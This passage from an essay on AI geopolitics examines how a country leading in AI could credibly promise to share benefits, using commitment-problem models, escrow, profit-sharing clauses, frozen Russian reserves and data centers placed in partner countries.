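*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives one main reason for doubting that a leader could do so, which is that other countries could copy its technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong replies that copying happens at ordinary human speed and would not keep up with a leader progressing a hundred times faster. That seems right about spies and leaks, but less so about AI that the leader's companies sell to foreign factories, which would speed up the buyers too. If copying is what stops a leader from outgrowing everyone else, a leader that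 wanted to do so would have to break any promise to share its technology, and would have to break it early, while other countries could still respond.

Military supremacy is the most disputed grade, since it would require overcoming nuclear deterrence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* illustrates how slowly states change their defenses with the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The class is supposed to serve until late in the century. But the leader would not need to overcome nuclear deterrence to seize collateral from a country without nuclear weapons. The United States could already overpower many such countries, but the political consequences restrain it.

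Partners can therefore rely on courts and public opinion only while the lead is temporary. If the leader is economically dominant, a collateral holder that can resist it may still be useful, provided the collateral is large enough. If the leader has military supremacy, the partners would be left with only what they had already received and any automatic penalty the leader had failed to disable.

### The case against irreversibility

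A leader that can't undo a promise can't correct mistakes in it either. The leader might promise to share a technology that proves dangerous, or pledge money to a government that later turns on its own people. An automatic penalty might take effect when nobody has broken the promise, and Patell and Guest worry that the results could be disastrous without an override. They also point out that once a country can bind itself, its adversaries have more reason to pressure it into unreasonable commitments.

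Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) treats this as a general objection to early deals, because people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. The worry is that they may later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time, rather than that they lost a fair bet. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Poor countries could make the same mistake by trading away a claim on future AI wealth for cash today.

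But waiting can also make an equal split harder to agree on, because one side may become too confident of winning to accept it. In the paper's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1. Both care about proportional gains, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble, but an agreement to share equally would give them 5,000 each. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92 percent, it would rather gamble than split equally. At 99 percent, the two sides could still agree on a deal, but the favorite would demand at least 91 percent of everything.

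The argument for hurrying relies heavily on that attitude to risk. If both countries cared only about the expected number of units, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each and a deal would add nothing. The example also assumes they agree on the odds. If each were 95 percent sure of winning, neither would accept an equal split. Even so, most governments would probably give up a lot to avoid a large chance of losing almost everything.

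Forethought proposes several safeguards, and some of them would weaken the promise. A first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, leaving the rest for later talks. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But if one side is dominant by the time of the later talks, it can dictate the new terms, and both sides may race to be the stronger one when the agreement expires. The parties could also let a future AI model that they agreed on cancel a deal it judged badly conceived. That would help with honest mistakes, but a leader that wanted to get out of the deal would have a strong incentive to influence the model.

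A cap on how much anyone can commit fits better with a binding promise. The paper suggests limiting individuals to perhaps 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar limit for states would restrict the damage from a bad deal without giving the leader a way out of a good one. A smaller promise is also easier to back, because the leader gains less by breaking it. In the earlier example, collateral of 20 stops being enough when output passes 160. If the leader had promised 5 percent instead of 10, the same collateral would be enough until output reached 320. The rival would have to decide whether the smaller share was still worth slowing down for.

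## Transfers made before dominance

A leader cannot take back a benefit that its partners have already enjoyed, so it can make a promise believable by front-loading it, which means delivering most of the benefits while its partners can still refuse to cooperate. Suppose the leader is the United States, and it offers a partner country new hospitals in return for ten years of electricity. If it builds all the hospitals in the first two years, the partner does not have to trust it to keep its promise during the other eight.

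The Marshall Plan was a front-loaded transfer of money and modern technology from the United States to Western Europe after the Second World War. No later American government could have undone the resulting recovery. With AI, however, the leader may be unable to pay enough in advance, or a rival may take the payment and keep racing.

### What keeps its value

An early payment protects the recipient only if it is still worth something after the leader turns hostile. The main candidates differ considerably in how much value they would keep.

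| Transfer | What the recipient would still have | How it could lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Whatever it has already bought | The leader freezes deposits in its own banks, or stops selling what the recipient wants |
| Power plants | Decades of electricity | The leader withholds spare parts or seizes the plants |
| AI chips | A few years of computing | Newer chips overtake them, and the leader refuses to replace them |
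| Trained people | Their skills | They emigrate, or AI does their work more cheaply |
| Technical knowledge | All of it | The leader's newer methods make it obsolete |
| Medicines | The health of the people already treated | Supplies run out, unless the recipient can make its own |
| Defensive systems | Protection against known attacks | The leader knows their weaknesses and stops updating them |

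Knowledge is the hardest of these to take back. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, contrast two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt, and the company filed an open patent so that other manufacturers could use the design for free. Volvo could not have taken back the knowledge of how to make the belt once other manufacturers had it.

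Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that giving people technology often helps them more than giving money, partly because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. They may be right about aid, but a recipient that fears the leader also needs to be able to run and repair the technology by itself. It can do this with an AI model on its own computers, at least until the computers wear out, but not with a subscription to a model on American computers.

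Cash is the most flexible transfer, but a recipient that saves it may later find that most of what it wants to buy comes from the leader, so it would do better to spend the money soon on things that last. Defensive systems are most useful in the case the recipient fears, but the recipient would have to trust the leader's design or be able to inspect and change it. Chips and technical knowledge also last for some time, but they could help a rival re-enter the race. A data center that the leader builds abroad and still owns is not a transfer, although the host country may be able to seize it.

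### The most a leader can pay

Doubts about whether the other side will keep a deal can also lead to war. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this can happen even when two states understand each other's motives perfectly.

A state that expects to grow stronger could try to compensate its rival in advance. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, shows that this can fail when the state cannot afford the whole sum at once. It then has to spread the payments over several periods, and it may become strong enough to stop paying before it has finished.

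Powell uses Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups as one example. A poor majority governs a country, and an economic crisis gives the rich elite a chance to launch a coup. The government can cut taxes on the rich to zero but no lower, and one year without taxes may not be enough to satisfy them. It would then have to promise low taxes for several years. But both sides know that it would raise taxes once the crisis had passed and the rich had too much to lose from a coup, so the rich launch the coup during the crisis.

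Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the limit as a formula. Applied to a leader and a rival, it means that the rival will cooperate only if

*payment now + δ × value of its later position ≥ value of its alternative today.*

Here δ is the discount factor, so if δ is 0.9, a sum due next year counts for 90 percent of the same sum today. The payment can't exceed what the two countries have available this year. The later position can be worth at most what is left after the stronger leader takes everything it could get by force, because the leader would break any promise that left it with less.

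Suppose the United States and China have equal incomes, and measure value in years of their joint income. With a discount factor of 0.9, this year's income and all future income are together worth 10 years. If China refuses to cooperate and fights for dominance, it has an even chance of winning everything, but the fight destroys 30 percent of the total. Fighting is therefore worth half of the remaining 7 years to China, or 3.5 years.

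If China cooperates, the United States becomes dominant next year and can take everything at no cost, so China's later position is worth 0. The most China can receive this year is the whole income of both countries, which is 1. This is 2.5 years of income less than China expects from fighting, so China fights, even though both sides would be better off dividing the 3 years of income that the fight destroys.

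In practice the gap would be even wider, because China already has half of that year's income and the United States can't give away all of its half. If the United States gave up 5 percent of its income, China would have 0.525 of that year's total and the gap would be almost 3 years.

In Powell's model each payment comes out of that period's income, but real countries also own assets and can borrow. The United States could hand over gold or foreign investments, though China could lose them again later. It could also borrow from other countries to pay China. But those lenders would depend on a dominant United States to repay them, so they would face the same problem as China. Borrowing helps only if the lenders trust the United States more than China does, or have leverage over it that China lacks.

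The rival's later position can also close the gap. Even with a payment of a full year's joint income, which is impossible, China's position next year would have to be worth about 2.8 years, or 28 percent of the total. Suppose a dominant United States could take everything from China, but only in a fight that destroyed 30 percent of the total. The fight would leave it with 7 of the 10 years, so it could credibly agree to leave China as much as 3. With the payment, the offer would then be worth up to 3.7 years, which is more than China's alternative. However, a dominant United States might offer much less.

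A transfer that makes the recipient harder to coerce can be worth more to it than the same amount of cash. If the United States gives China a defensive system that costs $10 billion instead of $10 billion in cash, the system may improve the terms China can get years later. A leader would hesitate to give it for the same reason.

Whether power can shift this quickly is an empirical question. Powell suggests that economic growth has historically changed the military balance too slowly to cause wars in this way, although he warns that realistic numbers for such simple models are hard to choose. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI is different, and that commitment problems create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. This argument assumes that AI would bring dominance quickly, and people who doubt that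 AI could overcome nuclear deterrence would reject that assumption.

In most benefit-sharing bargains, a country gives up much less than its chance at dominance. A partner that supplies electricity can ask for monthly payment. The Chinese planners in the earlier example, who would lose 80 by slowing down, would need no promise if they received 80 at the start. Front-loading transfers is hardest when a rival must give up its own chance to lead.

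### Taking the payment and racing anyway

Suppose the United States pays the 80 on the first day. China could keep the money and continue training its largest models, or even spend it on more chips. The United States would therefore want to pay only after China slows down, but China would want the money first.

The United States and China could divide the bargain into small steps. If the United States pays 10 at a time and China extends its pause after each payment, neither side risks much more than 10. China could also stop its training runs without dismantling its data centers, so that it could restart if the payments stopped.

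Small steps limit what each side can lose, but a side may still gain by cheating. Suppose that pausing training for a month costs China 8 and is worth 12 to the United States, which pays China 10 at the start of each month. Each side then gains 2 a month. If China takes a payment and secretly keeps training, it saves 8 but loses its monthly gain of 2 once the United States finds out. If that happens within the month, China comes out ahead by cheating only if it expects the arrangement to last fewer than four more months.

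A known end date can make the whole bargain fail. China would cheat in the last month, so the United States would not pay for that month. The month before would then be the last that mattered, so China would cheat then, and the same reasoning applies back to the first month. Without a fixed end date, the arrangement can survive if there is at least an 80 percent chance each month that it will continue, because China then expects at least four more months.

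The United States also has to notice cheating quickly. If detection took three months, China would save 24 by cheating before the payments stopped, and would have to expect another 12 months of gains for honesty to be worthwhile.

Under the folk theorem, a general result in economics about such exchanges, players can always sustain an outcome that wastes nothing if the game repeats forever and they care enough about the future. Powell points out that players in a repeated game face the same situation every time, so no large, rapid shifts in power upset their cooperation. A race toward dominance could change the situation a great deal from one round to the next.

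In a more extreme case from Fearon, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the encounter doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. Exchanging small steps works only while each side can survive the other's worst betrayal and respond to it.

### Gradual concessions and sudden jumps

Even if nobody cheats, a series of small concessions can leave a country in a position it would never have agreed to at the start. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the land each side holds affects its chance of winning a future war. In each round, the first state proposes a division and the second accepts it or fights. In the model, the first state can always find a demand small enough for the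 second to accept, even though each concession weakens the second state, and war never happens.

For example, suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, that a war would cost the second state as much as all the land yields in a year, and that the discount factor is again 0.9. The first state then takes an extra 1 percent of the land every year. If land had no effect on military strength, the first state would take 10 percent at once and then stop. So the second state concedes land more slowly when land affects military strength, but no single year's loss is large enough to justify a war, and it eventually loses all its land.

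Fearon finds that when one state gradually concedes land to another, the two usually settle into a stable balance if a little more land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. If it changes them a lot, the state that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all of its land.

Computing power could play the same role as land. China might accept a yearly payment to fall slightly further behind, consider each payment fair, and end up unable to resist American demands. To avoid this, it would have to charge for the bargaining power it loses each year as well as for the cost of the pause.

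Suppose that one more year of cooperation lowers the value of China's alternative from 3.5 years of joint income to 3.3. To accept this, China needs 3.5 minus 90 percent of 3.3, or 0.53. It already earns half of the joint income, or 0.5, so the United States has to add 0.03, which is 6 percent of American income. That is huge for foreign aid but possible.

If a sudden jump in capability might make the United States completely dominant during the year and leave China with nothing, China needs a larger payment to accept the risk.

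| Chance of a jump to dominance this year | Payment needed, as a share of American income |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 125% |

Above roughly 16 percent, even the entire income of the United States is not enough. The figures are based on the assumption that China cares only about its average outcome, and a more cautious government would ask for more. They are also based on a contest for total dominance, so they greatly overstate what a partner with less at stake would need.

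Making smaller, more frequent payments doesn't solve the problem, because a monthly payment has to come out of one month's income, while a jump in any month could take away China's whole future. Fearon reaches a similar result. If taking the far bank of a river would give one state a sudden military advantage, and that state already prefers war to the current division, the other may fight to keep even a small piece of land. He finds that this happens when the states care enough about the future, however small the jump is. War can also happen when a concession has some minimum size.

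A single AI training run could cause a jump in the leader's power if it produced a system able to do most AI research by itself. Some concessions are also hard to divide, since a leader can't publish a fraction of a working model. Gradual exchange is therefore most useful early, when neither side expects the next step to be decisive. The two sides could also slow the leader's advance, so that the rival's position declined by no more than the leader could compensate for.

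### Proposals and actual transfers

Dennis and colleagues collect many proposals for sharing AI's benefits, which differ in when the recipient would get something it can keep. Some companies might pledge to give away their profits above a certain threshold, for example. This is the opposite of front-loading, because the company would pay only after becoming extremely rich. Governments that planned to fund more foreign aid out of AI-driven growth would also pay late.

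Other proposals could deliver benefits sooner. Governments could pool computing power for researchers in many countries, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could subsidize cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. But if the leader still controls the computers, it can cut off access, leaving recipients with only what they have already produced. Basic digital infrastructure is more durable, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that interested donors could start funding it immediately.

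The release of open models has already transferred benefits on a large scale. Dennis and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded them hundreds of millions of times. A developer can't delete copies from other people's computers, so this benefit is more likely than most to last if the developer turns hostile. The price of remote access to advanced models was also falling quickly, but companies can raise their prices again.

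Download counts are weak evidence of how much people have benefited from open models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no internet access, and running a large model also takes chips and electricity. Open models are also available to countries whether or not they cooperate with the leader, so releasing them gives no country a reason to slow down or supply anything in return.

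When a leader offers a transfer as part of a bargain, its partners should count only what they have received. If the United States announced $10 billion of computing equipment over five years and delivered $1 billion in the first, the remaining $9 billion would still be a promise, and some of it might fall due after the United States had become dominant. A partner that supplied all its chips in the first year would be relying on that promise. It could instead ship a tenth of the chips for each tenth of the equipment it received.

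## Money, shares and computing power held by third parties

The leader can make its promise of any payments due after it becomes dominant more credible by putting something valuable out of its own reach beforehand. The usual way is escrow, in which an independent third party holds an asset and releases it only on terms both sides have agreed. The leader could also give its partners shares in its AI companies, so that what they receive grows with its wealth.

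### The terms of an escrow

Suppose the United States is the leader, promises China and several partners $100 billion in ten equal payments, and deposits $80 billion with Switzerland as security. Before anyone hands over money, the parties have to settle five questions.

| Question | A possible answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What does the leader deposit? | Gold and other countries' bonds | The sum looks trivial once the leader is far richer |
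| Who holds it? | Switzerland, on its own territory | The leader threatens or bribes the Swiss |
| What counts as a breach? | A payment that is short or 90 days late | The leader pays in equipment and overstates its value |
| Who decides? | One arbitrator from each side and a neutral chair | The leader refuses to appoint its arbitrator |
| When does the leader get it back? | $8 billion after each $10 billion payment | The arbitrators release money for payments that never arrived |

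Patell and Guest see the date on which the deposit is returned as a serious problem. If the United States recovered its deposit on a fixed date, or when its AI reached some level of capability, it could behave well until then and break its promise the next day. They are discussing a promise not to attack, which never ends, so any date is too early. A promise to pay a fixed sum does end, and the custodian can return the deposit in proportion to the payments. In the example, the United States always has $8 on deposit for every $10 it still owes. A promise to pay a percentage of AI revenue forever would have the same problem as a promise not to attack, because it never ends.

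Patell and Guest offer two remedies. The leader could deposit something it can still use, such as chips in another country that it operates remotely, so that it never needs the deposit back. Or the custodian could keep the deposit until long after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI capability. That would protect the others for a limited time, which they could use to negotiate a lasting settlement or to catch up. The leader would want this period to start early, so somebody else would have to judge when it had reached that level.

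The deposit must also be large enough to matter to a dominant leader and small enough for today's politicians to accept. It could start small and grow, as long as the leader adds to it while the others still have leverage. Suppose again that keeping the promise costs the leader 100, and that the loss the others can inflict by withholding supplies falls from 150 to 20. The leader has no reason to default as long as that loss and the deposit total at least 100.

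| Loss the others can inflict by withholding supplies | Smallest deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 |

The leader has to make each addition to the deposit before the others' leverage falls to the next level. If it refused, it would lose its supplies and whatever it had already deposited. But this works only if the leverage declines gradually. If a single training run could cut the leverage from 150 to 20, the leader would have to deposit the whole 80 before that run began.

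A leader with powerful AI might also take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it saw the leader attack someone, so that the leader would have to strike the custodian and its victim at the same time. This remedy is less well suited to a default, because a leader that only wants to stop paying can seize the deposit while its payments are still up to date. The agreement should therefore treat any attempt to recover the deposit early as a breach. Dividing the deposit among several countries would also help, since the leader would have to coerce all of them.

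### Collateral that nobody wants to keep

The leader has worries too, because paying China $80 billion after an American default would give China a reason to provoke one or to claim that one has happened.

Businesses face a similar problem when one firm asks another for security. The economist Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared such security to the hostages that rulers once exchanged, and developed the comparison in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to hand one over as a hostage. The king should send the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to find an excuse to keep her. By this reasoning, good collateral is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

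Williamson's formal model complicates that advice. A supplier has to buy equipment that is useful only for one customer's order, and the customer may later cancel. Suppose that the equipment costs $10 and that making the product costs another $30. When the time comes, the customer may value the product at anything from nothing to $100, with every value equally likely. Competition keeps the supplier's average profit at zero. Williamson's formulas then give these results:

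| Customer's collateral | Price on delivery | Chance of delivery | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 50% | $12.50 |
| $10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels | $40 | 70% | $14.50 |
| $10, worthless to the supplier | About $45.50 | 64% | About $10.80 |

Posting collateral that the supplier can use makes the customer better off, because the supplier no longer charges for the risk of a cancellation. Posting collateral that the supplier can't use is worse than posting none, because the customer still loses $10 whenever it cancels and the supplier gets nothing to cover its equipment.

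Collateral that the recipient can't use seems better suited to a benefit-sharing deal than to the model. The customer in the model often has a good reason to cancel, so it forfeits its collateral about a third of the time. A leader's deposit is supposed to be large enough that the leader never forfeits it, in which case it hardly matters whether the partners could use it. It would matter if the leader defaulted anyway, because the partners would then want compensation. One compromise would be to pay the partners $30 billion of the forfeited $80 billion and send the other $50 billion to a cause that neither side controls, such as vaccines for poor countries. The United States would still lose the full $80 billion, but China would gain much less by inventing a breach.

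Williamson also warns that a supplier may claim to have spent more on equipment than it did, or follow the exact terms of a contract while making it hard for the other side to perform. China could likewise exaggerate how much it lost by pausing training. No contract covers every contingency, so the two sides will have to bargain over whatever is left out. His suggestions include using arbitrators who know the business and having both sides put something at risk. China could make its own deposit, which it would lose if inspectors found that it had secretly kept training.

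### Russia's reserves abroad

Countries have rarely, if ever, put large sums in escrow to guarantee their good behavior, but Russia unintentionally came close to doing so. It invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though institutions in the European Union held about €210 billion of its assets, according to Associated Press' *Moscow court orders Euroclear to pay compensation to Russia’s central bank* (2026). The Russian state agency TASS, in *Euroclear refuses to unfreeze Russian Central Bank’s assets* (2026), puts the total frozen by the EU and the G7 countries at about €300 billion.

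This is weak evidence against escrow, because Russia had not agreed beforehand to lose the money if it invaded, and may not have expected to lose it. It is better evidence of how a custodian behaves after a breach. European governments froze the assets, but for almost four years all 27 EU members had to agree every six months to keep them frozen, as the Swedish research institute SIEPS explains. A single refusal would have released them. On 12 December 2025 the EU removed that risk by freezing the assets indefinitely.

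A week later, European leaders met to decide whether to fund a loan to Ukraine with Russia's frozen assets. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a clearing house in Brussels, and the leaders could not convince Belgium that it would be safe from Russian retaliation. They borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. According to OSW's *A bitter compromise over EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine has to repay the loan only if Russia pays reparations. If Russia doesn't, the EU reserves the right to use the assets.

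Belgium had reason to worry. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion rubles, or about $250 billion. Euroclear disputes the ruling. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that sanctions and Russian countermeasures had directly cost Euroclear €233 million so far that year, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. The assets earned €3.6 billion over the same period, so Euroclear could easily cover its expenses. Most of the interest goes to support Ukraine, which had benefited from €8 billion of it by August 2026, less than 4 percent of what the EU froze.

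In autumn 2026, using Russia's frozen assets themselves still ranked last among the options. On 18 November, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine told a conference in Kyiv that bringing them into talks on the next EU budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). Nine days later, EU leaders ended a summit without agreeing on a further €45 billion loan. *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the assets as still in dispute and the leaders as due to discuss the loan again in December.

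The freeze already penalizes Russia, which can't spend the money. But Russia may hope to recover the principal in a peace settlement, so it expects to lose less than €210 billion. Ukraine, the victim of the breach, has received only interest. The governments that hesitated were facing a country with a much smaller economy than the EU's. A custodian that had to defy a dominant United States would have far more to fear. An escrow agreement should therefore settle in advance where the money goes after a breach, so that nobody has to assemble a coalition to confiscate it. The partners should also promise to cover the custodian's losses.

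The legal form of the deposit also matters. According to *Time for the EU to Decide*, from the Polish research institute PISM, the EU's loan plan rests on the view that European institutions owe money to Russia's central bank rather than hold Russian state property, and that sanctions stop them from paying. A debt is easy to freeze because the debtor only has to do nothing. For the same reason, the United States should not make its deposit in dollars. An American bank or the American government would ultimately owe the money, and the United States could order it not to pay the Swiss. It could not block access to gold in a Swiss vault this way.

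### A promise that grows with profits

A claim on the leader's profits grows as the leader does, unlike a deposit of gold. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one version, the Windfall Clause, a binding agreement by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large relative to world economic output.

Under an illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

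Suppose world output is $100 trillion and the company earns $3 trillion in a year. It keeps all of the first $100 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2 trillion, which is $400 billion. The total is $409 billion, or about 14 percent of its profits. A company that earned $500 billion would owe only $4 billion.

The company can afford to sign early because it will probably never have to pay much. Its shareholders expect to lose little, and would lose a lot only if they were already extremely rich. For the same reasons, signing is weak evidence of good intentions. A company could also reduce its reported profits by reinvesting everything it earned or by moving income to a firm that had not signed. The clause would not bind the company's government.

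### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise and later changed it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit would get everything beyond the caps, so most of any enormous windfall from AI was supposed to go to a charity.

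In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

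Whether this was a good trade for the foundation depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. As an invented example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times, or $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $130 billion from a 26 percent stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would get only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. The real caps varied between investors, and the warrant would narrow the gap. Even so, the foundation gained in ordinary outcomes and gave up a great deal in the extreme outcome that a promise to share a windfall is meant to cover.

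OpenAI made this change openly and needed Microsoft's agreement. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general eventually chose not to object, on conditions that included the foundation keeping the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

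These checks had some effect, and the result may be better for the charity than a cap that OpenAI might never have reached. But the only parties with a say were OpenAI, its investors and American officials. Humanity in general, the intended beneficiary, had no vote and probably no right to sue. If a company can change its promise with the consent of its investors and its own country's regulators, a foreign partner should assume that it will do so when enough money is at stake. A contract that names the partner as a beneficiary and requires its consent to any change would protect it better, although the question of who would enforce the contract would remain.

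### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments could also own shares on behalf of their citizens. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for American adults. If the fund kept these shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years. Unlike payments under the Windfall Clause, these transfers would start immediately.

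In August 2025 the United States government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants that the previous administration had awarded the company but not yet paid out. Intel had expected to receive that money without giving up any shares. So the government gained its stake by changing the terms of an earlier promise, and Intel was in no position to refuse.

Shares for American citizens give China or Taiwan nothing. A partner government could buy or receive shares of its own, and Bostrom's proposal for worldwide ownership of AI companies relies on foreigners being able to do so. But American law would then determine whether that government could vote its shares, sell them or collect dividends. The United States could freeze the shares, as the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022. A shareholding therefore leaves the partner's property under the leader's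 control, unlike an escrow, in which other countries hold some of the leader's property.

The partners could ask for both shares and a deposit. A custodian abroad would hold the leader's deposit and give it to the partners if the leader froze their shares. The deposit would have to be worth roughly as much as the shares and grow with them.

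## Placing AI data centers in partner countries

In this section, the leader is the United States and its AI companies. A deposit that has to grow with the leader would be easier to afford if it consisted of chips abroad that the leader could keep using, as Patell and Guest suggest. The leader would build data centers in another country and run its models there over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host country could cut the power or seize the machines.

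*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for arms-control-style agreements, in which two rivals jointly monitor a data center in a neutral country. They would mainly use it to check that both are keeping the agreement. But if they also did ordinary AI work there, a country that left the agreement would lose the computing power it had there. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals move chips to neutral territory gradually, in matching steps. In a benefit-sharing deal, the United States could place a tenth of its chips abroad before China slows down and another tenth afterwards.

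### Host control and remote control

The host controls the site, and the leader controls most of what happens on the chips.

| | Host country | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Land, electricity, cooling, cables, and who may enter | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), software, spare parts, new chips |
| Can do in a dispute | Cut the power, seize or destroy the chips | Erase the weights, lock the chips, stop sending parts |
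| Cannot easily do | Run the leader's models or keep the chips up to date | Get the chips back without the host's consent |

The leader could post its own guards, as countries do at their embassies, but Harack and colleagues warn that any such scheme must assume the host can take the site by force. The models are poor collateral because the leader has copies at home. If the host seized the site, the leader would lose the use of the chips and the money it had spent there.

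Chips in a partner country can still serve as collateral if the United States can lock them remotely. Some hardware runs at full capacity only with a license, a signed digital permission that can expire. If the United States controls the licenses, it can make the chips useless to the host, but it can't use them either. This fits Williamson's rule for good collateral, since the host would gain little by inventing a breach. But if the host's own hospitals and ministries run on the same chips, the United States could deter the host from acting on a real breach by threatening to shut the chips down, unless several parties shared control of the licenses.

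Ordinary contract terms could do more damage to the chips' value as collateral. If the United States may remove its chips at 90 days' notice, it will remove them before it breaks its promise. If the host paid for the chips, it would have to destroy its own property to enforce the promise. Political risk insurance would reimburse the American companies for part of their losses, as would an investment treaty that entitles them to compensation for seizure. For the chips to work as collateral, the agreement would have to ban early removal, make the United States pay for the chips, and rule out compensation once an arbitrator had found a breach.

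### How quickly the leader could replace the chips

Suppose that 20 percent of American AI capacity is abroad and the United States loses all of it. It has 80 units left out of 100. If its capacity doubles every year, it is back to 100 in about four months. In general,

*time to recover = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)).*

| Share lost | Capacity doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
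|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 3.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Even after the United States returns to its former level, it is behind where it would have been without the breach, because it would have kept growing during those four months. If the lost chips would have helped pay for or design new ones, it stays four months behind. If its factories produce the same number of new chips either way, it returns to its former level in about three months instead of four, and a year after the breach it has 180 units instead of 200.

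A four-month delay could decide a close race, so the United States has reason to fear losing its foreign chips while China is near. Once the United States is dominant, the same delay may cost it only some income. Suppose it has promised 10 percent of its AI revenue, and revenue rises with capacity from 100 this year to 200 next year and 400 the year after. If it defaults now, it saves 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. If its factories keep to their schedule, losing the foreign chips costs it 20 a year, so by the end of the third year it has saved 70 and lost 60. Even if half of its capacity had been abroad, it would come out ahead in the fifth year if revenue kept doubling.

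The calculation assumes that suppliers keep selling to the United States after the breach. If Taiwan stopped delivering chips when the host cut the power, American capacity might stay near 80 until the United States could make enough chips itself. The penalty would also last longer if electricity were scarce. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and that new AI campuses can wait years. A site with its own power supply may therefore be harder to replace than the chips inside it, at least until AI speeds up construction.

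Unlike gold in a vault, the collateral can grow with the leader's computing capacity, but only if the leader keeps building abroad. If the United States stopped adding foreign chips while its total capacity doubled every year, the foreign share would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent after one year and 5 percent after two. Losing 5 percent of its capacity would set the country back less than a month. The agreement should set a minimum foreign share and treat falling below it as a breach, so that the leader can't prepare to default by quietly building everything at home.

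Chips also become less valuable as collateral as they age. If they lose a quarter of their original value each year, a site that the leader filled all at once is worth little as collateral in its fourth year, and the leader could default just before the next replacement was due. If the leader replaced a quarter of the chips every year instead, their total value would stay between about 38 and 63 percent of their original price. To provide a given amount of collateral, the leader would then have to put roughly twice as many chips abroad as their purchase price suggests.

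### The Gulf campuses

American companies already plan to run AI on a large scale in the Persian Gulf. They and their hosts are building these sites for commercial and diplomatic reasons, not as collateral for a promise to share benefits. But the sites give some idea of who would control what if data centers were used that way.

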